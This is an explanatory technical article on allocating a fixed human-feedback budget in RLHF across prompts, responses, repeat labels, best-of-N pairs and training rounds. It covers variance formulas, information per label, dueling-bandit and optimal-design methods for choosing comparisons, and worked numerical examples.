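# Dividing a fixed human feedback budget across prompts, comparisons and training rounds

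## What a human feedback budget buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which response to a request is better. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. The judgements mostly come from paid annotators, also called labellers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, since updated, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgement by another AI model. A small contract with a labelling company costs roughly $500,000. The same sum can buy very different collections of data, depending on what the buyer has the annotators look at.

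### From a prompt to an updated model

A prompt is the request or conversation to which a model responds, such as a question about why the sky is blue. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for producing responses. It writes two answers, A and B, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. An annotator reads the prompt and both answers and chooses A. That choice is one comparison. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold whole conversations with the model and make such a choice at every turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

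The comparison next helps to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

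If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference, or margin, is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. About 73 judgements in 100 should favour A, and the other 27 should favour B even if nobody misreads anything. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged. A comparison therefore gives direct information only about responses to the same prompt, and the reward model can learn about other prompts only through features that the responses share.

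Training adjusts the reward model to make annotators' choices more probable, by minimising −log P(chosen response preferred) averaged over the comparisons. With a margin of 1 in favour of A, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A choice to which the model already gave a high probability therefore changes it little, which is the starting point for methods that pick informative pairs.

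The last step needs no annotators. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model can score reliably. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI trained the reward model on labelled responses to 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

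Direct preference optimization (DPO) shortens this path. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reward-minus-penalty objective has a known best policy for any given reward. Turning that relation round expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(response) = β × log(probability under the best policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

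Here β is the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels, and each comparison can train the policy directly. Training raises the policy's probability of A relative to B, without a separate reward model or any sampling. The annotators' task stays the same, but basic DPO learns only from the responses that people compared, whereas a reward model can use what it learned from their judgements to score responses to other prompts.

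### Four choices and one product

A developer has to decide how many prompts to cover, how many responses to sample for each, and how many comparisons to make among them. The developer also chooses the annotation depth, which is the effort put into each item beyond one quick pick, such as a second or third opinion, a finer grade, written reasons, or a fact check. The developer can spend the budget all at once or over several rounds, each a cycle of sampling responses from the current policy, labelling them and retraining. Bai and colleagues ran such cycles roughly weekly. The argument for using several rounds is that training changes the policy, so a reward model trained only on the old responses ends up scoring text unlike its training data.

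The choices multiply:

budget = rounds × prompts per round × comparisons per prompt × labels per comparison × cost per label

Take $12,000 and a price of $1 per label. The money buys 12,000 labels, and here are three ways to use them.

| Plan | Rounds | Prompts per round | Comparisons per prompt | Labels per comparison | Different prompts | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair for each prompt | 1 | 12,000 | 1 | 1 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
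| Every pair among four responses | 1 | 2,000 | 6 | 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Three opinions, four rounds | 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The first plan covers six times as many prompts as the second, but the second shows in more detail how responses to the same prompt differ. The third has more accurate labels. With the margin of 1 from the earlier example, a single annotator picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and the majority of three independent annotators picks it 82% of the time. Three quarters of the third plan's comparisons also involve responses from a policy that has already had some training. These figures don't show which plan produces the best model.

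Judging each comparison more thoroughly can raise either of the last two factors. Extra opinions raise the number of labels per comparison, and slower work raises the cost of each label. If annotators checked facts and charged $4 per label, the first plan would shrink to 3,000 prompts. The product also leaves out fixed costs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared AI labels with human ones, estimated the cost of a human label at $0.67 but noted that this excluded annotator training and the price difference between experts and crowdworkers.

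### Why the unit matters

Researchers count budgets in comparisons, responses read, hours or money, and these units do not convert at a fixed rate. For example, an annotator who ranks four responses reads four texts and produces an order for all six pairs, but needs only four or five comparisons to do so. One way is to compare A with B and C with D, then merge the two ordered pairs with two or three more comparisons. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than five, because four responses have 24 possible orders and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16.

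So the same work counts as four, five or six units, or as one if the unit is the prompt. In the second plan above, the buyer paid for all six pairs one at a time. If the buyer paid for at most five judgements per prompt, the same money would cover 2,400 prompts. The sixth pair would then be inferred, and the buyer would lose the chance to catch an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily, so six of them are worth less than six comparisons on separate prompts. OpenAI met this problem when its labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time.

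When labelling is priced by reading time, extra responses add proportionally less to the cost if the prompt is long relative to the responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calculated its $0.67 figure by applying Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words of an average summarisation example. At that rate, a 200-word post with two 50-word summaries costs $0.66 to label. With four summaries it costs $0.88, so a third more money buys six pairs instead of one. If the prompt is a 20-word question and each answer is 300 words, a pair costs $1.36 and a set of four costs $2.68, nearly double. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four responses so that the time spent reading the prompt was spread over more options.

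A word rate covers reading but leaves out the time spent deciding. For simple requests, the whole task can still be quick. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each, at a median wage of $21 an hour. That is about 70 comparisons an hour, or a little under a minute each. At Lambert's 2026 prices, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost at least $10,000.

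Every extra pair on a prompt counts against the budget if an experiment fixes the number of comparisons, but most of these pairs add nothing if it fixes the amount of reading, because annotators have already read the responses. Two research teams can disagree about the value of extra responses for this reason alone.

### What the labels are for

A human feedback budget can be used to build an accurate reward model, train a better policy, or evaluate finished models reliably. The first two goals differ, even though the reward model exists to train the policy. Accuracy usually means the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, but the policy also needs score differences large enough to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores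 to the responses the policy is likely to write. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between those scores can improve the policy faster.

The proof shows that this can happen, and measurements suggest that something like it does. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, correlated well with results when the reward model picked the best of several finished responses, but only weakly with results after PPO training. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality. An experiment that stops at reward-model accuracy therefore measures only an intermediate product. Bai and colleagues reported both reward-model accuracy and policy performance, and called policy performance more relevant.

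Evaluation labels are used to test whether one model is really better than another, not to train either one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled existing collections of human ratings to simulate a good model and a slightly worse one, then looked for the smallest budget, counted as items times ratings per item, that would tell them apart. That budget depended on the measure of quality, even within a single dataset. On a set of texts that people had rated for offensiveness, a measure based on the whole spread of ratings needed 1,000 ratings, best divided as 100 on each of ten items. A measure based on the most common label needed 5,000, best divided as one per item. Repeat ratings help in the first case because disagreement is part of what the evaluation has to capture. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM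 Judges Worth?* (2026) also argues that variation between people is not always noise to average away.

### Stand-ins for human labellers

Most controlled experiments on dividing a feedback budget use a simulated labeller, such as a reward model or an AI judge, instead of people to choose between responses. One reason is cost. To compare ten ways of dividing 10,000 comparisons, a researcher needs ten datasets, which would cost $30,000 at the human price that Dubois and colleagues paid and $600 with their simulated annotators. Simulation also gives researchers a known right answer to check results against. Ziegler and colleagues built a mock labeller that always chose the text a classifier of product reviews rated more positive. They found that a policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

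A labeller like that never contradicts itself, so a second label on the same pair adds no information, and the experiment cannot show when repeat labels are worth buying. People are much less consistent. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own picks of the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They attributed the disagreement partly to pairs of similar outputs, which have no clear right answer.

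Simulated labels that match people's average agreement can still change the outcome of training if they vary too little. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as an annotator and found that it agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, against 66% for another human, but its choices varied far less. With human labels, training a policy further towards high reward improved it up to a point and then made it worse, because the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With the single GPT-4 annotator, this decline never appeared. It returned when the team used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. That version ranked training methods almost exactly as human data did, which is good evidence that simulation can work for comparing methods, at least on the simple single-turn requests in the test.

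Random flips are still a crude model of human error, since they affect easy pairs as often as hard ones. An annotator is more likely to make a mistake on two long answers that differ in one technical detail. Random flips also omit fatigue and the gradual shift in a person's standards over hundreds of similar items. Lambert lists this shift among the things that reward modelling ignores.

Simulated labellers also answer immediately. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated every judgement when comparing ways to choose pairs, and its best method needs the results of each round before it can choose the next round's pairs. According to Lambert, human data arrives in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least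 1,000 requests waiting with their labellers at any time, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind. Experiments that ignore this delay will tend to make frequent rounds look more worthwhile than they are.

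## Theory on new prompts, extra responses and repeat labels

The simplest theory leaves out rounds and waiting times. It assumes that the developer settles the whole plan in advance, without using early labels to choose later items. Dividing the budget is then a sampling problem, much like deciding how many towns to visit for a survey and how many households to interview in each.

### If prompts are free

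Suppose the goal is to estimate the average score that annotators would give a model's responses. The developer draws N prompts at random, samples M responses to each, and has an annotator score every response once. The budget is T = N × M scored responses. The estimate is uncertain because scores vary both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. V_between is the variance of the prompts' average scores, and V_within is the variance of scores within a prompt, averaged over all prompts.

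For one randomly drawn prompt, the mean of M scores has variance V_between + V_within/M. Extra responses smooth out the differences among themselves, but they leave the prompt as easy or as hard as it was. Averaging over N independent prompts divides both terms by N:

variance = V_between/N + V_within/(N × M)

With a fixed budget, N equals T/M, so this becomes

variance = (M × V_between + V_within)/T

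Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, derived this formula for a different purpose, measuring how far apart two language models are. M multiplies only V_between, so the variance is lowest at M = 1, with as many prompts as the budget allows. This is because a second response to an old prompt is a new draw of the response but not of the prompt.

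The size of the loss depends on the two variances. If V_between is 1 and V_within is 4, one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a variance of 0.005, and four responses to each of 250 prompts give 0.008. The second plan is only as precise as one response to each of 625 prompts. If V_within is 100 instead, the figures are 0.101 and 0.104, so the choice hardly matters.

### If prompts cost money

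Oyama and colleagues assumed that new prompts are always available and add nothing to the bill. In practice somebody has to write or collect a prompt, and an annotator has to read it. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_r the cost of each response. A prompt with M responses costs c_p + M × c_r, so a budget of B dollars buys B/(c_p + M × c_r) prompts. Putting that number in place of N in the first formula gives

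variance = (c_p + M × c_r) × (V_between + V_within/M)/B

Once multiplied out, the top line has only two terms that depend on M. One is M × c_r × V_between, which rises with M, and the other is c_p × V_within/M, which falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest where they are equal. Solving for M gives the best number of responses per prompt:

M* = √((c_p/c_r) × (V_within/V_between))

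At the Google Cloud reading rate used earlier, a 200-word post costs $0.44 to read and each 50-word summary costs $0.11, so c_p/c_r is 4. If V_within is also four times V_between, M* is √16, or 4. With V_between set to 1, a budget of $880 gives these results:

| Responses per prompt | Cost per prompt | Prompts | Responses | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.55 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.0031 |
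| 2 | $0.66 | 1,333 | 2,666 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | $0.88 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | $1.32 | 666 | 5,328 | 0.0023 |
| 16 | $2.20 | 400 | 6,400 | 0.0031 |

Setting M to half or twice its best value adds only about an eighth to the variance, so rough guesses at the costs and variances are good enough. A small pilot can estimate the variances if it samples at least two responses per prompt, because V_within can't be estimated from one response per prompt.

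The optimal number of responses per prompt, M*, depends on the kind of task. For a 20-word question with 300-word answers, reading the question costs about 4 cents and each answer 66 cents. With the same variances, M* is 0.52, which in practice means one response per prompt.

### From an average to a reward model

This analysis is about estimating an average, which is only analogous to training a reward model. A reward model has to rank responses to prompts that nobody labelled. Each comparison needs two responses, so M = 1 is impossible. V_between also has a different meaning, because a prompt to which every answer is good raises the average score, but that shared advantage cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

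The closest link is in the training step, where each update follows the average gradient over a batch of comparisons. Comparisons on the same prompt often push the model in similar directions, and the variance of the average gradient then splits into between-prompt and within-prompt parts, as before. This is a reason to expect new prompts to help more than extra pairs on existing prompts when both cost the same. It gives no usable value for M*, because the gradient variances change as the model learns. Pairs that share a response are also not independent draws, and only training runs can show how far the analogy holds.

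### Repeat labels on the same item

A second opinion adds one more layer to the calculation. If K annotators score each response and V_label is the variance of their scores for the same response, the variance of the average gains a third term, V_label/(N × M × K). For a fixed total of L labels, the whole becomes

variance = (M × K × V_between + K × V_within + V_label)/L

K multiplies the first two terms and does nothing for the third, so K = 1 is best when labels are the only cost.

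Comparisons give a similar answer, which is easiest to see by counting information. Call a prompt with its two responses an item, and suppose that each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three labels thus raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. To compare this with labelling three items once each, start from an item on which A and B are equally likely to be better. That is one bit of uncertainty. A label that is right with probability q removes

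1 + q × log₂(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

bits of it. This is 0.12 bits for a single label at 70% and 0.25 bits for a majority vote at 78.4%. Three single labels on three items provide 0.36 bits in total, about 44% more than the vote.

Part of the loss comes from taking a majority vote rather than from repeating labels. A unanimous vote, which happens 37% of the time, is right 93% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single label. A dataset that records only the winner doesn't show which kind of vote produced it. Keeping all three votes gives 0.31 bits, which recovers about half of the loss.

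*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) analysed this loss for logistic models, which include the Bradley-Terry model. With m labels per item, a model fitted to majority votes has √m times the asymptotic variance of one fitted to every label. Items with uncertain outcomes provide most of the information for fitting such a model. Majority voting makes the outcome nearly certain on all but the closest items, so only about one item in √m remains informative.

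Majority votes also exaggerate the strength of preferences. If the true margin is 1, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority vote of three labels would estimate a margin of about 1.5. A developer who has paid for three labels should therefore train on all three.

### When repeats still win

Repeat labels are worth buying when the item itself is expensive compared with a label. In the 70% example, three votes on one item give more information per dollar than single labels if the item costs more than about 27% of a label and the developer keeps every vote. If the developer keeps only the majority result, the item must cost more than about 85% of a label. For example, an expert might charge $50 to write a hard physics problem, and judges might charge $10 each to compare two solutions. One label per problem then costs $60 in total and gives 0.12 bits. Three labels cost $80 in total and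 give 0.31 bits, which is nearly twice as much information per dollar.

Ordinary chat data is different because collected prompts and sampled responses cost very little, so reusing them for repeat labels saves little. Repeat labels don't save reading time either, because a second annotator has to read the prompt and both responses again. Reading is therefore part of the cost of each label.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also concluded that, for training classifiers when examples are cheap and labels expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, as long as the workers' accuracy is above a threshold. In practice, the result of a comparison such as the one in *Clean or Annotate* (2021), between 12,000 examples labelled once and 4,000 labelled three times, also depends on the learner and the noise.

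Repeat labels are most often used in evaluation sets, but the theory on their use there is divided. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a test set used only to identify the more accurate of two binary classifiers. They proved that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the right classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion parameter settings found no exception at smaller budgets.

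Suppose two classifiers are compared using labels that are right 70% of the time. The better classifier's expected lead per item is then 0.4 times the true gap in accuracy, because wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises the factor to 0.568, a gain of 42%. Spending the same labels on three times as many items improves the ratio of lead to noise by a factor of √3, a gain of 73%. If the classifiers are 85% and 75% accurate and their errors are independent, 600 labels identify the better one about 96% of the time with one label per item and about 92% of the time with majorities of three. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with human ratings of documents, where one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many.

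Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including a high cost for unlabelled items, as with the physics problems, and a bias in the errors that favours the worse classifier. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 100 items and the better one is right on 70. Annotators find those 70 hard and label 65% of them correctly, but they label 95% of the other 30 correctly. With single labels, the better classifier wins only 47 of the 100 items on average, and a larger test set of the same kind would make the wrong verdict more certain. Using the majority of three labels per item, it wins just over 50, and with five labels about 54.

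Taking a majority vote over repeat labels works only if most annotators would get each item right. If each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. In reward-model training, when most annotators share a bias toward long answers, a majority vote makes that bias more common in the labels.

The case for repeats is stronger when the evaluation should also measure disagreement, as with the offensiveness ratings described earlier. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulator to five datasets of human ratings, covering subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. One simulated model gave ratings distributed exactly like people's, and the other gave ratings whose distribution differed from people's. The simulations used between 100 and 50,000 ratings in total, with between 1 and 500 per item. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings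 or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure of quality, and the smallest budget that was enough nearly always had more than ten ratings per item. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion again gained most from repeats.

In these simulations, each model also produced as many ratings per item as the people did, at no charge, so some of the benefit may come from knowing the models' behaviour better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in a similar simulation that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items.

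Majority votes aren't justified even when the goal is to respect disagreement. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that if a classifier's value lies in agreeing with individual people, scoring it against a panel's majority gives a biased estimate of that value. Suppose opinion splits 55 to 45 on ten items and 90 to 10 on nine others. Classifier A sides with the majority only on the ten close items, and classifier B only on the nine lopsided ones. Scored against the majority of a very large panel, A would get ten points and B nine. Scored against single raters, A would average 6.4 and B 12.6, which better reflects how often people would agree with each.

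### Pairs built from the best of N responses

Instead of labelling more pairs per prompt, a developer can use extra responses to build one better pair, which the variance formulas don't cover. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. N here is the number of responses to a single prompt, which the earlier formulas called M, and N = 2 is an ordinary comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs and how that depends on N.

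They began with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. The reward model's ideal margin between two responses y and y′ is then

margin = N × log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

If y is at the 90th percentile of quality and y′ at the 60th, and no single response is very common, the margin is about 0.4 at N = 2 and 2.8 at N = 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these margins give a 60% and a 94% chance of preferring y. A wider margin makes a pair's order easier to learn from limited data, because an error in the learned reward reverses the order only if the error is larger than the margin.

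The two practical versions have no such exact target. In both, the chosen response is always better than the rejected one, so a model with unlimited range could keep lowering its loss by widening every margin. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, for models with a limited range, the result approaches that of the matching simplified version as N grows.

The margin also depends on which model writes the responses. It grows faster with N if many of the responses fall between y and y′ in quality. In a test on safety data with N = 4 and 512 pairs, sampling more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. In safety data, the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, and middling responses lie between them.

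A drawback of a large N is that it narrows the range of comparisons in the data. If a prompt has five possible answers, ranked from first to fifth, the best one appears in nearly every large sample and wins. The data then contain comparisons between the best answer and each of the others, but few between the third and the fourth. If the rejected response is always the worst in the sample, nearly every pair compares the first with the fifth.

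Connectivity measures this loss. Two candidate reward functions can assign different margins to the same pair. Connectivity is the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs divided by the same average on the test pairs, for the two candidates that make this ratio smallest. A value near zero means that two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so the training data cannot show which is right. Connectivity fell as N rose in both the synthetic and the real data. The theorem is consistent with an exponential fall but doesn't prove one, because its upper bound includes a term that stays constant as N grows.

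The accuracy bound, which Pukdee and colleagues proved for the first simplified version, combines the two effects. In words:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs far enough apart in quality − estimation penalty

The penalty is proportional to a complexity term divided by N² times the connectivity. The complexity term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Raising N reduces the penalty through N² but increases it through the connectivity. The constants are unknown, so nobody can calculate the best N from the bound.

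The team therefore recommended a larger N when preference labels are scarce, because the penalty is large and wider margins reduce it. When labels are abundant, they recommended a smaller N and using the saved computation for more pairs. A smaller N saves computation, but the bound gives no reason to expect it to outperform a larger one, because the penalty vanishes for every N with enough pairs and the first part of the bound never gets worse as N rises.

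In the synthetic experiment, which used 16 artificial items, a small neural network as the true reward, and test pairs drawn uniformly, N = 2 did overtake larger values of N. Larger N gave higher accuracy with few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

The more realistic experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of requests, with responses from Llama 3.1 8B and an existing reward model as the simulated labeller. Larger N again did better with few pairs, and the differences shrank as the data grew, but smaller N never overtook it. The team suggests that missing comparisons mattered less because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. The reward model being trained was also much simpler, a single trainable layer on a frozen language model, which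 may have helped it predict comparisons it had not seen. The evidence for preferring a small N on accuracy alone therefore comes only from the artificial task.

### The cost of finding the best response

These results measure the budget in finished pairs and don't count the comparisons needed to find the best response, which is a serious omission for a human feedback budget. The paper acknowledges that a larger N requires more searching, but says a knockout tournament needs no more than log₂(N) comparisons. In fact, log₂(N) is the number of rounds. Each comparison eliminates one response, so finding the best of N takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Finding both the best and the worst of 16 takes 22.

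The correction changes the meaning of one of the main UltraFeedback results. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With people as the judges, the two datasets would have required the following work:

| Unit | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Comparisons | 30,720 | 8,192 |
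| Responses read | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Words read, with 200-word prompts and 50-word responses | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |
| Words read, with 20-word prompts and 300-word responses | 9.9 million | 5.1 million |

With the paper's figure of four comparisons per prompt, both plans would need exactly 8,192 comparisons. The correct figure is 15, so the larger N needs almost four times as many comparisons as the smaller N for the same accuracy. The larger N requires less reading only if the prompts are long, the responses are short, and an annotator can pick the best of 16 in one pass.

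The theory also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. If annotators are right in 70% of comparisons, the best of 16 responses wins all four knockout rounds only 24% of the time. Best-of-N training also keeps only one pair per prompt, although the annotators have made 15 comparisons that could all have been used for training. A large N makes more sense where people can quickly spot the best option, which Pukdee and colleagues suggest is often true of images, or where an automatic judge picks the best response.

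## Theory on choosing pairs adaptively and on the number of rounds

A developer who sees some labels before choosing the next items can use the rest of the budget for the comparisons that look most informative. The standard mathematical model for this is the contextual dueling bandit. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees some context, picks two options, called arms, and sees only which one won. The quality of the arms depends on the context. For a language model, the prompt is the context, the two responses are the arms, and the label identifies the winner.

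Many algorithms for this problem aim at low regret, the total loss from having picked options worse than the best one. For a single comparison, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, define it as

regret = reward of the best response − average reward of the two responses shown

If the best available response has a reward of 3 and the annotator compares responses with rewards of 2 and 1, the regret is 1.5. If a learner never improves, its total regret grows in proportion to T, the number of comparisons. Good algorithms slow the growth to √T or even log T.

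### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling deals with uncertainty by acting on a random draw from what the data make plausible. Options with few results get widely varying draws, so they sometimes come out on top and get another trial. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, adapted the idea to comparisons among K fixed options with no context. The algorithm records how often each option has beaten each of the others, and repeats four steps:

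1. It works out the highest plausible win rate for every pair, and keeps only the options that would beat the most rivals at those rates.
2. It draws a random win rate for every pair, from a distribution that narrows as results accumulate. The first pick is the remaining option that beats the most rivals in this draw.
3. It makes a new draw of every option's win rate against the first pick, leaving out options that almost certainly beat it. The highest draw decides the opponent. The first pick itself also competes, with a fixed win rate of one half.
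4. A person compares the two options, and the algorithm updates its record.

Suppose one option beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while a runner-up loses narrowly to it but beats all the others every time. Without step 1, the runner-up would keep getting picked, because in a random draw the true winner would often lose to about half its rivals. Step 1 eliminates the runner-up after enough comparisons between the two.

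The algorithm is designed to minimise regret, which Wu and Liu measured using the share of rivals that an option beats. They proved that total regret grows no faster than K² log T. If one option beats all the others and there are no ties, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T.

### How informative one comparison is

Recording wins for every pair is useless when nearly every response is new. Theorists therefore usually assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as numbers from the last layer of a language model. The learner then has only d weights to estimate, and each comparison helps predict others. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) adapted Thompson sampling to this setting in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* and proved a regret bound of about d√T, which is close to the best possible.

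Let z be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let w be the weights. The margin is then w · z, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into p, the chance that the annotator prefers A. A label is informative about the weights if a small change in them would shift p noticeably, compared with the noise in the label. The rate at which p changes with the weights is p(1 − p) × z, and the label has variance p(1 − p). Statisticians define information as the squared rate divided by the variance:

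information = (p(1 − p))² × zzᵀ / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ, the outer product, is a d × d table of the products of every pair of entries of z. It shows which combinations of weights the label gives information about. The sum of these tables over all labels is the information matrix, and its inverse approximates the uncertainty of the estimated weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For the same feature difference, an evenly matched pair is worth nearly three pairs on which annotators agree 90% of the time, and about 25 on which they agree 99% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier calculation in bits, where more reliable labels were worth more, because that calculation measured information about which of two responses is better rather than about how features translate into reward.

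The feature difference isn't usually the same, however. If responses differ in only one feature, a small margin means a small feature difference. With a true weight of 1, the margin equals the feature difference, and the numbers are as follows:

| Margin | p | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
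| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative margin is about 2.4, where annotators would agree 92% of the time. In this case, always choosing the closest pair would mean choosing the least informative one.

Close pairs are valuable when the responses have large differences that cancel out. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1. If one answer is two points more accurate than another but two points less brief, the margin is zero. The margin is also zero for two nearly identical answers that differ by a tenth of a point on each feature, again in opposite directions. In each pair, annotators are equally likely to choose either answer, but a choice in the first pair gives 400 times as much information about how they trade accuracy against brevity. A developer looking for close pairs should therefore look among dissimilar responses and skip near-duplicates.

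At the other extreme, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that many regret bounds contain the inverse of the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). If rewards range from −5 to 5, that factor is about 22,000. Their algorithm pairs the response that currently looks best with an opponent that also scores well and whose margin is still uncertain. The exponential factor then affects only a part of the regret that grows with log T, so it matters less as T increases.

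### Labelling where uncertainty is greatest

Maximum-uncertainty selection uses the information matrix to choose both the prompt and the pair. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm fits the weights to all labels so far, then calculates the uncertainty of the predicted margin for every available pair as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the information matrix plus a small constant term. An annotator labels the pair with the highest uncertainty, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm chooses pairs to reduce uncertainty, regardless of the quality of the responses. Das and colleagues proved that, with this method, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt falls roughly as 1/√T.

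They also proved that choosing prompts at random can leave a shortfall that does not shrink. Their example has N prompts, each with two responses. The responses differ only in the first feature on every prompt but one, where they differ mainly in the second. A learner that never gets a label for that prompt credits only the first feature and picks the wrong response there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the shortfall on that prompt is 9.2. The active algorithm would label that prompt within its first two choices.

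The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the shortfall is less than 0.001. The example therefore supports active selection when rare prompts matter a great deal, as they may in safety training, but only weakly when the goal is average quality.

D-optimal design, an older statistical method, plans all the labels together, dividing them to maximise the determinant of the information matrix. This minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design instead minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's margin. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two goals lead to the same division for linear models, so D-optimal design also minimises the worst-case estimation error.

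Suppose 99% of prompts have the feature difference (1, 0), the other 1% have (0, 1), and every choice is close to a coin flip. With 1,000 labels, three ways of dividing them give these results:

| Division | Labels on common and rare prompts | Standard error, common | Standard error, rare | Average variance over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 990 and 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.0080 |
| D-optimal | 500 and 500 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0080 |
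| Best for the average | 909 and 91 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.0048 |

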